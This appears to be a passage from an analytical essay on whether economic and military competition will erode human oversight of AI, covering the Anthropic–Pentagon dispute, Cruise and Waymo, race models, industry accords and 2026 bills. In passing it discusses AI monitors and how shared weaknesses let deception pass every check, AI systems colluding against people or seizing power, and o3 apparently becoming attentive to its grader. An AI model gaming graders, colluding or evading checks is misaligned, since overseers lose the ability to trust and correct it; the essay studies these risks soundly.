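States can also press developers to drop restrictions, as happened to Anthropic the same week it revised its policy. The US Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. It then wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without any human involvement.

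Anthropic announced its refusal on February 26, 2026. The next day, about an hour before the department's deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would treat the company as a supply chain risk, a measure normally used against firms connected with foreign adversaries. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

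This case is ambiguous, although at first it looks like the clearest example of a competitor losing ground because it insisted on human checks. Anthropic kept its limits and lost a customer, and OpenAI took the business within hours. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The two companies' terms may have differed more in who would interpret and enforce them than in what they allowed. Anthropic also lost the business through a government order, not because a supplier with fewer restrictions offered better or cheaper software.

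The department's spokesman said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, or in illegal surveillance. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military can carry out. Amodei argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons safely, but he didn't rule them out forever.

Anthropic's limits were a check by a supplier on its customer, and the military still had its own rules requiring human judgment over the use of force, so the dispute doesn't show that a human check on weapons disappeared. The department wanted to remove an outside guarantee that it would keep such rules. Military rivalry was part of the background, because Hegseth had made rapid adoption of AI a priority to stay ahead of adversaries. But a government with no foreign enemies might also resent a supplier that tried to limit its powers. The case is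 good evidence that a powerful buyer can punish a supplier for restraint, but weaker evidence that competition between states was the reason.

### Cruise, Waymo and the case for keeping control

Driverless taxis are a case where the less careful competitor lost. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

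Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had expanded more cautiously and continued to grow. By the spring of 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Under a simple version of the competition argument, the company that took more risks should have pushed Waymo out.

However, both companies had removed the most direct human check, a driver behind the wheel ready to brake, and kept only staff who could assist a car remotely. The case therefore shows that carelessness can ruin a company, but not that customers or regulators will preserve a particular human check. Waymo's success suggests that a company can survive without a driver if its software is safe enough, so survival without one may depend more on reliability than on competition.

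Regulators were also responsible for much of what happened to Cruise, which lost its permits before customers had time to leave. When General Motors withdrew, it cited growing competition and the expense of expansion. A crash on a city street has witnesses, an injured person and a company that is easy to identify, whereas someone misled by an invented detail in a social media post may never find out, so the company responsible is less likely to face consequences.

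Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general argument from cases like this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be worth using in important work. Firms would then have their own reasons to keep control, and a growing share of human jobs would consist of specifying, monitoring and correcting what AI does. They count automatic limits, audits and systems that shut down safely when something goes wrong as forms of control, so a person need not approve each action. They also accept that some industries will race to the bottom unless regulators step in.

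Anthropic's data on its customers' agents give some evidence that companies keep human checks under competition, since many of these customers compete with one another. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. People seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. The figures probably overstate human involvement, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. A single measurement also can't show whether supervision was rising or falling, or whether the companies with more of it were doing better.

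Buyers' demand for control may also be easier to satisfy without human reviewers. The automatic reviewers sold with coding agents let a company limit what its software does while using much less of its employees' time. Narayanan and Kapoor would count this as control, and it may work better than a tired person clicking "approve". But if the reviewer is an AI system, a person still has to notice when it starts making mistakes, and a company whose profits depend on fast work may not want to pay for that person until after an accident.

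Their argument is also mainly about the firm's own control over its AI. A company that sells electronics has strong reason to stop its AI from giving away products or insulting customers, but less reason to stop a pitch that mentions silicone if the case sells and few people return it. Firms can therefore keep control of their AI systems while the public becomes less able to check what those systems do.

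## What could stop the selection

A law could let the public check what automated companies do, even when the companies see no reason to allow it. But a national law doesn't bind foreign rivals, and governments compete with each other too. Assadi asks what it would take for people to escape these competitive pressures permanently. He calls a future in which they don't escape an evolutionary future, where competition moves the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen".

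Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. A piece of land can feed more farmers than foragers, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to agree across a continent to remain foragers.

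A future can include plenty of competition without being evolutionary in this sense. A government may let bakeries compete because it wants good, cheap bread, and it can change the rules if it dislikes the result. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied also counts as a choice. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

### Three ways to escape competition

A world government could forbid a practice that gives one country an advantage over another. If it banned weapons that fire without human approval, no country would lose a war by obeying. Such a government might arise by agreement, although international bodies today can mostly only offer or withhold benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them building weapons.

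It might also arise by conquest, if one country's economy grew much faster than the others. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. That seems too high, because a country that outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 76%. Even a much richer country might not be able to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons.

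Competitors can also agree to restrain themselves without a ruler to force them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved to the next one each day and policed the system themselves. Countries made a similar agreement to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

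Agreements between military rivals are harder because each side has secrets it can't safely reveal. The United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy plan one. Rivals also can't guarantee that they will keep an agreement later. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the added territory would make the stronger country stronger still, and it could then demand more. Assadi mentions two ways to enforce a treaty: large deposits that a country would forfeit by cheating, and robots that the rivals build together to enforce it.

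A 2015 contest showed how such a joint project could go wrong. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analyzed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Inspectors checking a rival's AI systems would also struggle to spot such tricks, and they would have far more code to read.

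The remaining way to stop the selection is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a society ignore its competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers took over the mainland, because farmers didn't yet have ships that could reach them. A country whose computers and borders were nearly impossible to attack could similarly leave military decisions to humans, who are slower, even if its neighbors automated theirs.

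### How much the lower bound proves

Assadi combines these conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. He gives no numbers, but suppose that each condition has a 30% chance of arising if the earlier ones haven't. The chance that none arises is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

For this figure to fall below 5%, each condition would need a chance of just over 63%. That supports Assadi's main point that people who dismiss the possibility must be quite confident about at least one of the conditions. A further 10% chance that humanity died out or AI seized power first would lower the 34% to about 31%.

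The calculation gives a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. If it is only 50% likely in that case, the lower bound falls to 17%. There are good reasons to doubt that it is certain. Competition sometimes favors what people want, as when supervised AI makes fewer expensive mistakes, and rapid technical change can interrupt selection before it has gone far.

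Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, add a political reason. Marx saw real pressures toward lower wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis. But democracies taxed the rich, built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil, although nobody could have planned the details. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to respond similarly if AI takes their jobs. People who received a large share of AI profits would still be the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what people want.

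Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison Kulveit and colleagues draw between AI profits and oil money. A Gulf state owns its oil and needs only a few citizens to sell it, but a government that taxes privately owned AI depends on the owners to pay. If one company owned all the AI, they think voters could tax the company heavily or take it over. This answer is reasonable as long as officials and police carry out what voters decide, but it is weaker if the company's AI systems also staff the government.

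Voting rules would have to change if AI systems could vote, since anyone with enough computing power could create AI supporters. Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding AI systems that serve a particular person, or limiting the AI share of the total vote.

The argument from welfare states applies much better to competition within a country than between countries. Welfare states worked because a government could tax every company in its territory. The United States and China share no voters or tax office, so neither can overrule the other's decision to automate its army. The assumption that selection against human oversight is certain is therefore most doubtful for firms and more plausible for armed states.

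Even a sound lower bound wouldn't measure the probability that people lose oversight of AI. A world government might remove human checks for its own convenience, and competitors in an evolutionary future might keep some checks because they gained more from those checks than they lost.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks looks for protections that could work while competition continues, starting with the objectives developers give to AI systems. Developers can accidentally reward the wrong behavior, as people in Paris did in 1908 when they gave a dog a steak for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. The dog began pushing children into the river and rescuing them, and it got more steaks until people realized what it was doing. To avoid committing an AI to one mistaken idea of what is good, Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament". A moral theory that people thought had a 40% chance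 of being right would get 40% of the delegates, who would bargain with the others before the AI acted.

Good objectives can still fail because training rewards only the behavior developers can observe. They can also get lost when one system delegates to others. In 2010, one US government department was urging Americans to eat more cheese while another government agency was urging them to eat less saturated fat. An AI system that divided a large task among subordinate systems could end up with similar contradictions.

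A second set of protections would work inside the AI. If researchers could read a system's beliefs, they could require it to report its plans honestly. But a system might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe. People deceive themselves too. In a survey Hendrycks cites, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. He also describes an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions even when nobody is watching. Another protection he describes uses neural networks to inspect other networks for hidden plans. He expects selection to work against any such constraint. A company whose module kept blocking profitable actions would also have a reason to loosen it.

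The most ambitious institution Hendrycks proposes is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that join forces to restrain any system that tries to seize power. He bases it on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how early humans banded together against bullies. The group would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and it could be disastrous if its members colluded against people. Hendrycks would therefore make the systems depend on people, but he admits that this dependence would be artificial and that competition would tend to erode it.

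He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where US deaths fell by 95% in twenty years. Aviation rules were written after crashes, but he argues that governments can't wait for comparable AI disasters before writing rules for AI.

None of these protections is reliable alone, so Hendrycks would combine many of them. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of dangerous systems. One system in a thousand gets past all three if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does if the same kind of deception works on every check. Adding checks helps much less when they share a weakness, as AI inspectors built from similar models might.

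Most of these remedies also leave a competitor free to save money by skipping them. Hendrycks recognizes this and ends by urging companies and countries to cooperate so closely that the competitive pressure disappears. Without such cooperation, the remedies need rules that bind everyone.

### When rules help and when they backfire

Rules can do harm if regulators misjudge the risk. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers for a large prize. A careful developer works at speed 1, while a careless one works at a higher speed *s* but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever approach has earned more.

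In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. Measured as a share of the prize per unit of time, the expected earnings are roughly:

- two careful developers: 1/2 each
- two careless developers: *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each
- one of each: *s*(1 − *p*) for the careless developer and nothing for the careful one

Developers as a group do better by being careful when 1/2 > *s*(1 − *p*)/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But selection favors care only if careful developers earn more on average across both kinds of opponent. That requires 1/2 > *s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*)/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

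If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, a rule that forces developers to be careful makes them worse off, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional disaster. Between the thresholds, a rule helps, because developers would all be better off careful but competition makes them careless. Above 78%, developers are careful without a rule. More competitors widen the range in which rules help.

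In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the distant prize, and careful developers do well. Han and colleagues find that developers can even be too careful, in that less monitoring would raise their average earnings when disasters are fairly unlikely.

The thresholds depend on some odd assumptions. One is that the careful developer gets no prize even if its careless rival suffers a disaster. If it won the prize in that case, the upper threshold would fall from 78% to about 54%, and competition would need less correcting. More seriously, the model includes only developers' gains and losses. If each disaster also caused public damage worth ten times a careful developer's expected earnings, the lower threshold would drop from 33% to a few percent. The model is therefore useful as a warning against applying one rule to every kind of AI, but it is a poor guide to how much danger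 the public should accept.

### What one company can do alone

In 2026 the idea of a coordinated slowdown in AI development moved from theory into politics. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the most advanced work. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, count more than 1,300 signatories. They also report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Dario Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown that would hurt their own employers.

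Anthropic's training delay in November did not bind other companies, and smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is a serious objection to the delay as a way to give the world more time, but the estimate doesn't measure whether the extra weeks made Anthropic's own model safer.

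*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of a much larger sacrifice. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving early, but a catastrophe caused by any lab ruins all three. A lab therefore gets the full advantage of its own speed but bears only part of the danger.

In the main example, all three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The results are:

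| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three labs race | 75% |
| One lab almost stops capability research | 57% |
| A rule delays all three by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A rule almost stops capability research at all three | 6% |

If only one lab adopts a rule to nearly give up the race, the rule achieves only about 27% of what it would if it bound every lab. The lab's rivals do slow down somewhat, cutting the share of their computing power that they put into the race from 50% to 35%.

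The 75% is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario. If Gan starts from 25% instead, the strict common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The advantage of a common rule is still large, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Joint promises

In September the President and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster.

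Audits might still make the race safer. If every lab in the model spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would give up some of the added safety to go faster, spending 75% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%. The model doesn't include how well auditors would catch a dangerous system, the part of the accord most relevant to human oversight.

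Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of agreement in November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also expected it to push labs toward more reinforcement learning. A limit based on a poor measure could therefore encourage the kind of training that seems to have made o3 more attentive to its grader.

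Whether joint promises can hold without a law depends partly on what companies can see of each other's actions. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole race, so a promise to go slowly does not hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, a firm that is ahead of safety research prefers to pause, and it is no longer stable for both to race. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, so it matters what each firm expects the other to do.

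Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain in their model, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Outside evaluators who work within companies could therefore help sustain a slowdown even if they find no flaws.

However, competition law may hinder coordination. Gan notes that regular meetings to set common standards could raise antitrust concerns, and suggests distinguishing agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output.

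Governments have made less definite promises. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this. A spoken agreement without inspections does little to reassure a general who suspects the other side of cheating.

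The two countries may also have different reasons to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and emphasizes the gap between them. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

### Binding laws and the charge of capture

Unlike a promise, a law can make a company worse off for speeding up. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

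By early December, members of Congress had made three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

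Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. In Gan's main example, a race that began the day the law passed would be finishing at about that time. Approval before release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model that a company is already using internally.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", accusing the company of seeking rules that serve itself, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics who warn that intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. The concern is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new one. But some of the proposed rules would restrict the leading companies most. For instance, a wait of 60 to 90 days after each much stronger model would affect only companies that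 have such a model.

A rule could also both protect established firms and reduce the danger. In Gan's model, having two labs instead of three slows the race and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Critics of regulatory capture and supporters of a slower race could therefore both be right about the same law, yet disagree about whether the lower risk justifies giving so few companies so much power.

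### The dangers of the cures

A world government would be the most complete way to end competition, and the most dangerous. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global dictatorship could last far longer than any national one, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. It could also let its economy and science stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Drawing on Robin Hanson, Assadi adds that even a well-meaning world government might decay without competitors to expose its failures.

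Goldstein and Salib point out that fears of a permanent dictatorship usually assume an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They regard elections, individual rights and the separation of powers as good protection against a permanent dictatorship. But a world government strong enough to end competition between states would come close to having unchallenged power, which would make those fears more realistic.

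They also give an example, with invented numbers, of why people shouldn't gamble on benevolent rulers. A small group with good morals plans to seize power, with a 20% chance of success, and produce a future half as good as the best possible one. Ordinary democracy and markets are certain to produce a future 45% as good as the best. If failure is worth nothing, the expected value of seizing power is 10% of the best future, and failure could easily be worse than nothing. But the comparison assumes that democracy survives the competition, and the argument about selection is that it may not.

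Goldstein and Salib doubt that a society could spend centuries reflecting on its future before making any large changes, unless it blocked even ordinary economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. A rule about the most advanced AI systems would be much narrower than such a halt, but courts, legislatures or outside inspectors would still need to check the officials who could halt training. Otherwise, the rule might preserve human oversight of AI but leave those officials accountable to no one.

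Assadi tentatively prefers agreements among many states to a world government. Such agreements leave people somewhere to go if one government turns bad. Stronger defenses might make agreement unnecessary, but they could protect a dictatorship as well as a democracy.

He also doubts how much anyone can do, because if competition shapes history as strongly as the argument claims, deliberate attempts to stop it will probably fail. This worry is weaker when there are few competitors. The heads of six companies signed the White House accord on a single day, whereas nobody could have gathered the first farmers to discuss whether to keep farming.
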